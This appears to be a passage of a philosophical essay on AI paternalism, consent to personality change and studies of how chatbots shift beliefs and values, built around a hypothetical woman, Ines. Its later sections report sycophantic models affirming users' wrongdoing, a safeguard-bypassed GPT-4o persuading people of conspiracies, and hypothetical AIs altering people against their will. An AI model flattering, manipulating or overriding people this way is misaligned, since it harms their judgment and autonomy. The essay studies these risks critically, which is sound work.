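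Critics doubt that such a right is useful. Aas's *In defence of mental integrity* answers two of their objections, that familiar rights already provide the same protection and that people can't have a general duty not to influence each other's minds. The second objection is serious for the strict version of the right, because a friend who cheers Ines up with a cake isn't really offering her a reason.

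In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer uses "direct" and "indirect" differently from Bublitz. Direct moral enhancement aims to produce particular ideas, motives or behavior, while indirect enhancement makes people more reliable at reaching the right ones, whatever they are. He prefers the indirect kind for large populations because, like Mill, he values disagreement. An implant that improved Ines's reasoning would be direct for Bublitz but indirect for Schaefer. A lecture that drilled her in forgiveness would be indirect for Bublitz but direct for Schaefer.

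### Ines and the four means

The table sets out what each view seems to imply if the AI acts for Ines's good without asking her first.

| View | Telling her about the debts | Arguing that the silence harms both sisters | Seating the sisters together | Cooling her temperament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quong | Not paternalistic, since it only informs her | Not paternalistic if the decision stays with her | Paternalistic if the AI doubts she could manage the matter herself | Paternalistic |
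| Sunstein and Thaler's test | Passes if she is glad | Passes if she is glad | Passes if she is glad and free to move | Fails beforehand, passes afterward |
| Levy | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect | Depends on the effect |
| Bublitz | Leaves her in control | Leaves her in control | Leaves her less control if she doesn't notice | Wrong unless she controls it |
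| Douglas | No violation | No violation | Probably no violation | Violation |
| *The Right to Mental Autonomy* | Permissible | Permissible | Not fully permissible | Impermissible |

Apart from Levy's, these views mostly agree about the columns at either end of the table and disagree about the one on rearranging Ines's surroundings. That column also covers two different kinds of action. If the AI seats the sisters together and Ines changes her mind, it will probably be because of something her sister says, which she can weigh for herself. If the AI stops her phone from showing photographs of their mother's house, her anger may fade without her having considered anything.

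The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a test that separates these cases: a nudge limits a person's autonomy if, once she knew about it, she would reject it and it would stop working. Disclosure doesn't always stop a nudge from working. In a study of choices about end-of-life care, a default option was no less effective when people were told it was there because defaults usually work. Ines might learn who arranged the table and still decide to stay in her seat. If she learned about the photographs, she would probably go and look for them. By this test, the AI may arrange the table, preferably telling her that it has, but should leave her photographs alone.

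*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI should rely much less on nudges, even well-meant ones, and help people keep forming their own judgments. That is a sensible default for an AI that can talk to everyone, although it can't avoid nudging entirely. Like a canteen setting out food, it has to present options in some order, and that order can affect what people choose.

### When contentment is weak evidence

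So far Ines's refusal has mattered a lot. But some people, like Sen's dominated housewife, have adapted their desires to terrible conditions. The philosopher Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), a book named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. On his account, people adapt in this way without noticing, unlike those who deliberately learn to want what they can have. One sign is that someone's ranking of two things reverses merely because one has become unavailable.

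In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described women in a dry region of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't think of their condition as unhealthy or wrong until a government program encouraged them to compare it with other possibilities. Nussbaum concluded that their earlier contentment was no reason to leave them as they were. She wanted governments to secure certain capabilities for everyone, including the ability to be healthy and well fed, without forcing people to use them, so that someone with plenty of food could still choose to fast.

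Serene Khader gives a more careful account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She asks whether a preference conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, whether it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and whether the person might give it up after thinking it over in better conditions. She warns outsiders against assuming that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who always gives her husband the best food may have made a shrewd bargain if he is the only earner and would otherwise throw her out. Fox quotes Rosa Terlazzo's related worry that people may come to see one another as "faulty or damaged creatures" and then stop treating some of them as equals.

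Nussbaum's and Khader's accounts both suggest changing a person's circumstances and then talking to her. Neither justifies an AI in directly altering her mind. An AI that only made a malnourished woman resent her hunger would leave her hungry and miserable. If it instead brought food and a well, and made sure that her husband couldn't throw her out, she could work out for herself what she had been missing.

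Under Khader's criteria, the AI has no special permission to change Ines's grudge either. Many people flourish without speaking to a relative, and Ines eats well, has friends and a job, and can phone her sister whenever she likes.

However, the idea is easy to abuse. If an AI says Ines has merely adapted to life without a sister and she denies it, the AI can treat her denial as further proof of how thoroughly she has adapted. Nothing she says could then count against the diagnosis. The safeguard is to require evidence independent of her contentment, just as doctors can establish malnutrition by weighing someone.

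A powerful AI would make so many new treatments possible that it would be much more tempting to dismiss people's contentment as resignation. Supporters of enhancement could say that people who accept aging, forgetfulness or grief have only made peace with what they couldn't avoid, and some of them probably have. But the AI can find out without altering anyone, by making the treatment available and seeing who wants it. Someone who turns down another fifty healthy years that she could have tomorrow isn't doing so because they are out of reach.

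The same suspicion applies to people's contentment with the AI itself. Suppose that after a generation under its care, hardly anyone wanted a say in how it ran things. If they had stopped wanting one because they had no chance of getting it, their contentment would not be good evidence that the AI was treating them well.

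## Consent to becoming a different person

An AI isn't being paternalistic if it asks Ines before making her calmer and leaves her alone when she says no. But her consent may count for less than usual. A patient who agrees to a hip replacement knows roughly what she wants from it, and a year later she will judge the result by much the same standards. If Ines agrees to become calmer, her standards may change along with her temper, and she may be quite a different person by the time she lives with the result. The AI could also ask her afterward, but the treatment would have shaped her answer.

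### How much of a person carries over

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) argued that a person's survival is a matter of degree. He described two psychological relations between a person at one time and a person at another. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or two expressions of the same lasting trait. Continuity is a chain of such links. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of her tenth birthday has no direct memory link to that day, but she is continuous with the girl if on every day since she remembered the day before. Connectedness can be strong or weak, and it tends to fade over long periods.

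In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared people with nations. Once historians know how the Norman Conquest changed England's people and government, there is no further fact about whether the same nation survived. He thought the same was true of a person after a great change of character, and that this mattered morally. He imagined a man of ninety, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thought the old man might no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him with his younger self.

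He made a similar point about promises. A woman can promise to help a friend and all of that friend's later selves. Promising on behalf of her own later selves is harder, because she can arguably commit only her present self. If consent works the same way, Ines's signature might not oblige a very different Ines to put up with the result.

Some philosophers reject this account entirely. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that personal identity "admits not of degrees" and is the foundation of all rights and obligations. On his view, Ines's consent would bind her completely however much she changed. Parfit denied that there is any such all-or-nothing fact. He conceded that someone who agreed with him could defensibly conclude that past commitments never bind anyone, but he also thought it plausible that commitments only weaken as a person's psychological connections to their past self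 weaken.

On this milder view, Ines's consent to a calmer temperament would retain most of its force, since she would keep her memories and most of her plans. Consent to becoming a posthuman with new desires and few of the old memories would have much less force.

### The Russian nobleman

In one of Parfit's examples about promises, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self. In middle age he does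 lose them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it, as long as his judgment is sound. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold does not release the friend, because addiction clouds his judgment. But the nobleman is sober and sane. He told his wife to ignore later requests, but that does not prevent him from releasing her. If a general orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later order, they should still retreat if he then tells them to. Parfit concluded that the wife can think herself still bound only if she believes she made the promise to someone else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

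Ines could ask an AI for a similar promise before the treatment. It would agree to change her back if she ever stopped visiting friends in trouble, whatever she said at the time. Suppose she does stop, and calmly refuses to change back. To keep its promise, the AI would have to alter a sane woman against her will for the sake of an earlier self who, in Parfit's sense, no longer exists.

The nobleman's case may persuade mainly because most readers prefer his early ideals. Suppose a young aristocrat despises the peasants and makes his wife promise never to let him give them anything. In middle age he comes to pity them. He has changed just as much as Parfit's nobleman, yet few people would say that his wife must keep her promise. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) also argues that the example is more complicated than Parfit allows, and that a world that followed his view of persons might be far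 harder to live in than he thought.

### Choosing to become a vampire

L. A. Paul raised a different difficulty in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks the reader to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and brings strength, speed and immortality, but it is irreversible. All the reader's friends have done it and love it. When asked what it is like, they say that a mere human couldn't understand.

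Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could learn only by having it, as tasting durian for the first time does. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or her sense of who she is. A transformative experience in the full sense does both, and Paul thinks having a first child is a common example.

Informed consent fails for such choices in two ways. First, a patient is supposed to compare what each option would be like for her, but the would-be vampire cannot know what being a vampire would be like for her. A more detailed description would not give her that experience. Second, even if someone could convey it, she would still have to decide whether to judge it by her human preferences or by the vampire preferences she would acquire. Her friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle that, because they are all vampires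 and already have vampire preferences.

Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences for the sake of discovery. Someone might become a vampire to find out what it is like and who she would become, regardless of whether she would enjoy it. She can act on that reason honestly, but her consent is then more like agreeing to a gamble than to an outcome, and an AI should tell her so.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that it is possible to imagine pregnancy and parenthood beforehand. She adds that even if it were not, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what other people say about their value. Similarly, Ines has had calm weeks and knows calm people, so she can imagine a good deal of what the AI is offering. She could also ask people who have had the treatment, as well as their old friends who have not had it and might notice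 a loss that the patients no longer mind. None of this would help much with a posthuman life, because no human has had anything close to one.

### Growing into a value

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a way of acquiring new values that remains a person's own doing. A student might take a class in classical music because she suspects the music has something in it that she can't yet hear. She can't give her full reason, because she would have to love the music already to understand that reason. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic". The student acts on a partial grasp of a value and expects to understand it better later. In the meantime she may rely on a more ordinary motive, such as wanting a good grade, while knowing that the grade isn't the point.

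On this account, people become parents gradually rather than in a single leap. They often spend years caring for other people's children, talking with a partner and imagining a family before they have a child, and they go on learning to be parents long afterward. Callard thinks such a person is responsible for who she becomes because she worked to become that person.

Ines could aspire to be forgiving. She might write to her sister once a month, badly at first, without yet feeling why it was worth doing. An AI could help as a music teacher does, by pointing out what she keeps missing. It could perhaps give her a mild drug on days when anger stops her from writing. If it adjusted her brain overnight instead, she might end up with the same temperament, but she would have had no chance to notice along the way that she was visiting her friends less often, and to stop the process.

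Aspiration does not protect against manipulation. A recruit who joins a cult because he suspects its teaching has some value also works hard to acquire values he only half understands. Callard's aspirant takes her direction from the person she is trying to become, so it matters a great deal whether the value is real and who described it to her. Still, the long process gives her many chances to find out she was wrong.

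### "I'll be glad I did it"

An AI might try to avoid these difficulties by predicting that Ines will be grateful. When people make decisions, they often count on retrospective endorsement, the approval of a change by the person it produced. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when they are right to do so.

Her first example seems harmless. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should. Then she considers a fourteen-year-old who wants to have a baby now. The girl can correctly predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, yet almost everyone thinks she should wait.

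Harman argues that the young mother's gladness can be reasonable. The mother may fully accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. The mistake is in a principle that seems to lie behind the reasoning, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, she should have that preference now.

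A person's reasonable preferences depend partly on whom she loves, and that changes. The girl does not yet love the child, so she does not yet have the reason that will later justify her gladness. The principle is still tempting because a similar one seems plausible for beliefs. A belief is always meant to be true, and the truth about a given matter stays the same. A future self who knows at least as much is therefore a kind of expert, and it makes sense to believe now what she will believe.

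Harman accepts that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence for it, because people are usually glad they did something because it was the better choice. The expectation is not good evidence if the gladness would come from misleading evidence, from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Comparing how glad one would be after each choice doesn't solve this problem. In Harman's example, Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet. She would be passionately glad of a fifth child, although the whole family would be worse off, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't have one.

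The calmer Ines might be glad she had the treatment because she sleeps better, which the present Ines already has reason to care about. She might also be glad because she loves her sister again or can no longer imagine having been so angry. Those feelings could be entirely reasonable without giving the present Ines a reason to agree to the treatment. An AI that reported only how satisfied its earlier patients were would be mixing good evidence with bad.

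### Margo's two sets of wishes

Courts and doctors already face a version of this problem when a patient has dementia. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She read mysteries but jumped from place to place in the book, and she painted the same simple picture day after day. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had signed an advance directive years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing Alzheimer's.

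Dworkin thought they should follow it. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still had experiential interests, but she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole. He argued that her earlier view therefore still had authority, even if following it meant letting a contented woman die of pneumonia.

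The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people sign such documents with little idea of what dementia will be like for them, and that many don't think of their lives as stories that need a fitting end. She argued that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them, who can still enjoy things. She also drew on Parfit to argue that if little connects the earlier Margo to the later one, it is unclear why the earlier Margo should decide whether the later one lives.

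A Dutch case made the conflict much sharper. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had earlier requested euthanasia in writing. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and relatives held her when she pulled back during the procedure. A court acquitted the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that doctors may act on such requests even when the patient can no longer confirm them.

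Dworkin's position has some force for Margo because nobody else can now speak for her life as a whole. It would not allow an earlier Ines to control a later one, because the calmer Ines can think about her life as well as she ever could. A directive from before the treatment should therefore not override her refusal to go back. An AI's designers should also worry about Dresser's argument, because an AI that considered only present contentment would have no reason to object to whatever had made the person so easily contented.

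Psychiatry offers a more hopeful case. Some people with bipolar disorder sign Ulysses contracts, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. While she is well, a patient agrees that doctors may treat her if she becomes manic, even if she refuses at the time. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analyzed written comments from 565 people in Britain with the disorder and found that 82% favored such contracts. Most supporters said that illness distorted their thinking.

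These contracts avoid much of the nobleman's problem. Mania clouds judgment, as addiction does, and it usually passes. The patient then returns to something like her earlier outlook, remembers at least part of what happened, and can cancel the contract if she thinks the treatment was a mistake. Ines would not return to her earlier outlook after a permanent change of temperament.

### Adding up a person's selves

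In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as something like a company whose members are her selves at different times, with neither the earlier self nor the later one as the sole authority. The present self is the chief executive and decides on behalf of all of them.

Under the rule, a person scores each possible outcome by taking a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves give it. If the outcomes are uncertain, she multiplies each score by the probability she now gives that outcome, then adds the products for each option. She chooses the option with the highest total.

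Suppose Ines's present and later selves would both rate staying as she is at 0. Her present self rates the change at −10, while the self it produces would rate it at +30. For simplicity, this example leaves out her past selves.

| Weight on present self | Weight on later self | Total for staying | Total for changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | −8 + 6 = −2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −6 + 12 = +6 |

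She should stay as she is under the first pair of weights and change under the second. The two options tie when the later self's weight is 0.25.

Pettigrew's rule also explains why asking people both before and after a change is not enough. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines someone who values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. If he adopts a child, those values will fall to 12 and 8, so he would say yes both before and after. But if his present values get a weight of 3/4 and his later values 1/4, parenthood scores 96 + 3 = 99. Remaining child-free scores 120, because his values would not change, so he would do better not to adopt, even though he would slightly regret it.

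Pettigrew therefore thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning makes the wrong comparison, even in the cases where Harman accepts it. In one of his examples, a cafeteria offers two menus. With the first, the diner takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then gets the sorbet. With the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate both, the sorbet slightly more, and then gets the ice cream. He will be glad he didn't get the sorbet after the second meal and wish he had got the ice cream after the first, even though the first is plainly the better meal. The right comparison is between how much he would like each meal, given the tastes he would have when he ate it.

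The rule needs a common scale for different selves, and finding one is a serious difficulty. The present Ines's −10 and the calmer Ines's +30 can't be meaningfully combined unless both use the same unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can't be averaged together to find the Earth's temperature. Pettigrew discusses several ways to set a common scale. An AI might estimate that scale better than people can, but Ines would have trouble checking the estimate.

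### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how someone weights her selves, though he thinks morality sometimes limits her choice. He suggests giving more weight to selves with whom she shares memories and beliefs, and to selves whose relevant values are close to her present ones. Past selves can also count if she now benefits from sacrifices they made. His example is Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician and lost interest two weeks ago. She may reasonably give those years some weight when she decides whether to join a band or study physics. Ines could likewise give weight to the self who went to the prison every month, if she still has the friend because of those visits.

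Giving more weight to selves with similar values matters when an AI can alter what people value. At a weight of 0.2, a later self who gave the change +30 was not enough to outweigh Ines's reluctance. But the AI could design a treatment that also made her delighted with the result. If the later self gave it +50, the total would be −8 + 10 = +2, and she should accept. Pettigrew would reduce a self's weight as its values move further from the present ones. If the weight fell to 0.1, the total would be −9 + 5 = −4, so she should decline. He favors this rule partly because equal weights would often imply that people should adapt their values to their circumstances, even in an oppressive society that they could have improved.

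Whoever picks the weights can still decide the outcome. Raising the later self's weight from 0.2 to 0.3 changes Ines's total from −2 to +2, and an AI could cause a shift like that by showing her friendly, familiar portraits of the woman she might become. Pettigrew thinks the person making the choice should set the weights. In his paper on nudging, he accepts a nudge only if the person's own weighted totals favor it both before and after. If she has not set any weights, a government may act only on strong evidence of how she would set them. It may not choose her ends for her, because an actor with that much power over people's lives should not shape their preferences. A benevolent AI would have far more power than most governments, so the restriction applies to it at least as strongly.

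His test nevertheless favours parenthood for another of his characters, who values remaining child-free at 12 and being a parent at 8, but would value being a parent at 128 if he adopted. With the same weights as before, parenthood scores 6 + 32 = 38 against 12. Pettigrew accepts that a government could legitimately nudge this man to adopt, although he now prefers not to. Many people would find that alarming, but a nudge leaves him free to refuse. If an AI used the same sum to justify altering Ines after she had said no, it would be treating a calculation about her good as her permission. The rule is better used to help Ines think, because it can show her that her answer depends on whether she gives her later self more than a quarter of the weight.

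### Which changes seem to alter a person

In five experiments for *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which changes people think make someone a different person. In one, participants read about a man who received a partial brain transplant after an accident. Each group read that he had lost something different, such as his ability to recognize objects, his memories of his life or his moral conscience, and then judged whether he was still the same person. Losing his conscience made the greatest difference. Across the five experiments, moral traits mattered most to participants' judgments of identity, memories somewhat less, and perception least.

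Strohminger and Nichols found a similar pattern among people who had watched a real person change. In 2015 they surveyed 248 relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's, or ALS. Relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages social and moral behavior, reported the greatest change in who the patient was. Relatives of patients with ALS, which mainly affects movement, reported the least. Changes in moral character best predicted the sense that the patient had become someone else, while memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. These relatives gave character far more importance than memory, whereas Parfit gave the two similar roles in his account of connectedness.

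Kevin Tobia showed in 2015 that the direction of a change also affects whether people think someone is still the same person. He based his story on Phineas Gage, the nineteenth-century railroad worker whose personality reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after the accident, and others read about a cruel man who became kind. Although each change was the reverse of the other, participants were more inclined to say the man was no longer the same person when he became cruel.

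Tobia's result shows that popular judgments about identity are a poor test of consent. Someone who thinks forgiveness is a virtue will tend to see the calmer Ines as the same woman, perhaps more truly herself, while someone who admires her loyalty will tend to think the old Ines is gone. They may agree about every psychological fact and disagree only about whether the change was good. An AI convinced that it was improving people would be especially likely to underestimate how much it was changing them.

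People are also cautious about changing these traits in themselves. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) reported four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance various abilities. Participants were much less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. But when an advertisement said the drug would enable a person's true self, rather than enhance it, participants no longer preferred the less fundamental enhancement. Advertising can therefore weaken a reluctance that might protect people from agreeing too quickly, and a capable AI would write more persuasive advertisements than the experimenters did.

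### What a consent procedure would need

For Ines, the most useful safeguard would be a temporary trial. Suppose the AI gives her a drug that cools her temper for a month and then wears off. When her old temperament returns, she remembers being calm, and she can ask her friends what she was like. She can then decide whether she wants the change after experiencing it, but while no longer under its influence. This borrows the best feature of Ulysses contracts, and it partly meets Paul's objection that people can't know what they are choosing. Repeating the trial with enough breaks would also show whether she kept wanting the change or only wanted it while she was calm.

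If the trials go well, the AI could make the lasting change in small steps, each of which she can undo. But a step might remove her wish to undo it, even if undoing it remained physically possible. She judges her other traits using traits such as her curiosity about her former self and her willingness to listen to criticism, so the AI should change these last, if at all. Small steps can also add up to a large change without any one of them alarming her. Before the first step, she could write down what she would least want to lose. At every later step, the AI would show her that statement, and would pause if she had begun to lose anything she listed. Unlike the nobleman's wife, the AI would not enforce the statement against her, but she would have to read it and decide again whether to continue.

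Someone other than the AI that carries out the treatment should describe it to Ines and record her answer. That could be a doctor, a friend or a separate system with no stake in the result. Given what Riis and his colleagues found about wording, she should hear the offer in at least two forms, including one that an opponent of the treatment would accept as fair. Reports from earlier patients should separate benefits that Ines already values from attachments that those patients have only because of the treatment.

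All this would make change slow, which has drawbacks of its own, and a procedure that nobody could complete would in effect ban change. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) draw on Paul to argue that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from the experiences through which values often change.

Some changes don't allow a trial. In Paul's story, nobody can be a vampire for a month, and a mind enlarged far beyond the human range might not be able to return to its old form. A person could still agree to such a change knowing it was a gamble. Her consent would give the AI permission to proceed, but it would be weak evidence that the change was good for her, and the AI could not strengthen that evidence by pointing to her happiness afterward.

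## How AI already changes people's beliefs and values

A consent procedure can protect people only from changes that somebody proposes. Conversations with AI are already common, and they may change people without anyone proposing a change. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults reported using AI every day. If ordinary conversation with an AI changes people, then even an AI that never touched anyone's brain could not leave them as they are.

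How much AI's influence matters depends on what it changes. *Constructive Alignment* sorts preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity (lasting commitments that fit a person's sense of who they are) and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Most experiments with AI concern beliefs or judgments about particular cases. A few measure values, and no researchers have tried to use AI to change anyone's temperament.

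### Changing beliefs with facts

The best-studied effect is on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 argue against it in a short conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that a brief intervention could not do this, especially one that only presented evidence.

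In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why conversations with AI change people's beliefs. In the first of two experiments, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time and measured belief on a 100-point scale just before and after it.

| What the AI did | Participants | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Argued against the theory, as in 2024 | 333 | 10.9 points |
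| Gave relevant facts without trying to persuade | 127 | 11.6 points |
| Argued in replies about half as long | 137 | 13.8 points |
| Argued after participants learned it would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 points |
| Tried to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 points |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so smaller ones may exist. In the second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat.

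The result for plain facts is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to leave minds alone, because even an AI that gave up persuasion would change people's beliefs whenever it answered them accurately. It could avoid this only by withholding relevant facts, which would hardly be respectful. Withholding facts can also influence people. If Ines asks what her sister did with the money from the house, an AI that didn't mention the debts would be influencing her too.

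Still, most believers kept their belief. In the original version of the first experiment, about one in six of those who had leaned toward "true" ended up leaning toward "false". People who called the theory very important to their view of the world moved less, by 8 points on average across the versions that used evidence.

AI can also change newer beliefs. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about both events. Some analyses also found less belief in other conspiracy theories one to two months later, but others did not.

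The same method can make people's beliefs worse. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed, which argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. It shifted people's beliefs in both directions. When it argued against the theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favor. True claims seem to have been somewhat more persuasive, but not enough to protect people from a system that argued for false ones.

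### Moral judgments and values

In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on moral advice from a chatbot. They gave Americans dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, along with advice from ChatGPT that argued for or against the sacrifice. The advice influenced participants' judgments, yet most said they would have judged the same way without it.

A later experiment, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that the advice swayed people even when it came with no reasons. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of moral dilemmas, which makes people receptive to advice, rather than to the chatbot's skill at arguing. With conspiracy theories, by contrast, removing the evidence removed most of the effect. Moral advice from a chatbot therefore looks more troubling than factual correction to philosophers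 who, like Douglas, judge an influence by whether it works through reasons.

These experiments did not show whether the influence lasts. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) followed 53 young adults in Hong Kong for about two weeks. Participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral topics. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was later 4.7, although that comparison included only 26 people. Ratings of the other acts barely changed.

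This result is uncertain because the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by themselves. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation, but the sample was small, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up. The title also overstates what the study measured. Participants changed their judgments of particular acts they had discussed, which falls short of a change in moral values, and their views on how severely to punish those acts changed much less consistently.

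Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did measure values in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 Americans to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner would rather stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people reason without recommending an action or advocating any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

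Compared with the readers, people who had talked with an AI shifted toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). Most of the shift came from giving more weight to values such as achievement and power. They did not report caring much less about others. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the groups no longer clearly differed.

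This is the most direct evidence on whether an AI can leave people as they are, and it suggests that an AI cannot do so completely, at least while talking to them. But the study did not compare the chatbots with human company, and ten minutes with a thoughtful friend might have had the same effect. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading. A shift that disappears by the next task is not the kind of loss that worried Cohen, but it could still have lasting results, because someone who accepts the job during those few minutes will have to move.

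### Flattery

Suppose Ines shows a chatbot her angriest letter and asks whether she was right to send it. If the chatbot praises the letter, that is what researchers call sycophancy, or excessive agreement, though it might seem to respect her character.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

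Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, over eight rounds. On a seven-point scale, those who got a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who got a less flattering one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated their chatbot's answers as better and trusted it more. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 people in all and drew the same conclusion.

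It is less clear how much of this comes from flattery itself. In a companion experiment with imaginary conflicts, the less flattering answer agreed with the Reddit readers that the person was in the wrong, so some of the difference may have come from one group being challenged. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with neutral answers instead. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

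Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the longer experiments in this field. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. By the end, the flattered group was less satisfied with its real-life social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a small difference on a measure the researchers had labeled exploratory. People in the flattered group spent as much time with others as before, but they came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. Their intellectual humility did not change.

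When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. So if everyone could pick an AI's style, as pluralists might suggest, many people would pick the one that makes human company less satisfying.

An AI that aims to preserve people as they are still influences them when it agrees with them. If it endorsed Ines's grudge against her sister every time she mentioned it, Ines's opinion of her sister would stay the same, but she might be less willing to write to her than if she had never asked the AI.

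### Real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide in advance what the AI will do. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what happens when people use AI as they please. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

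Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The classifiers also found signs that some of these harms had happened. About 0.048% of conversations showed someone adopting a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed someone acting against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. The data also come from one company's product, and the method could not track people across conversations.

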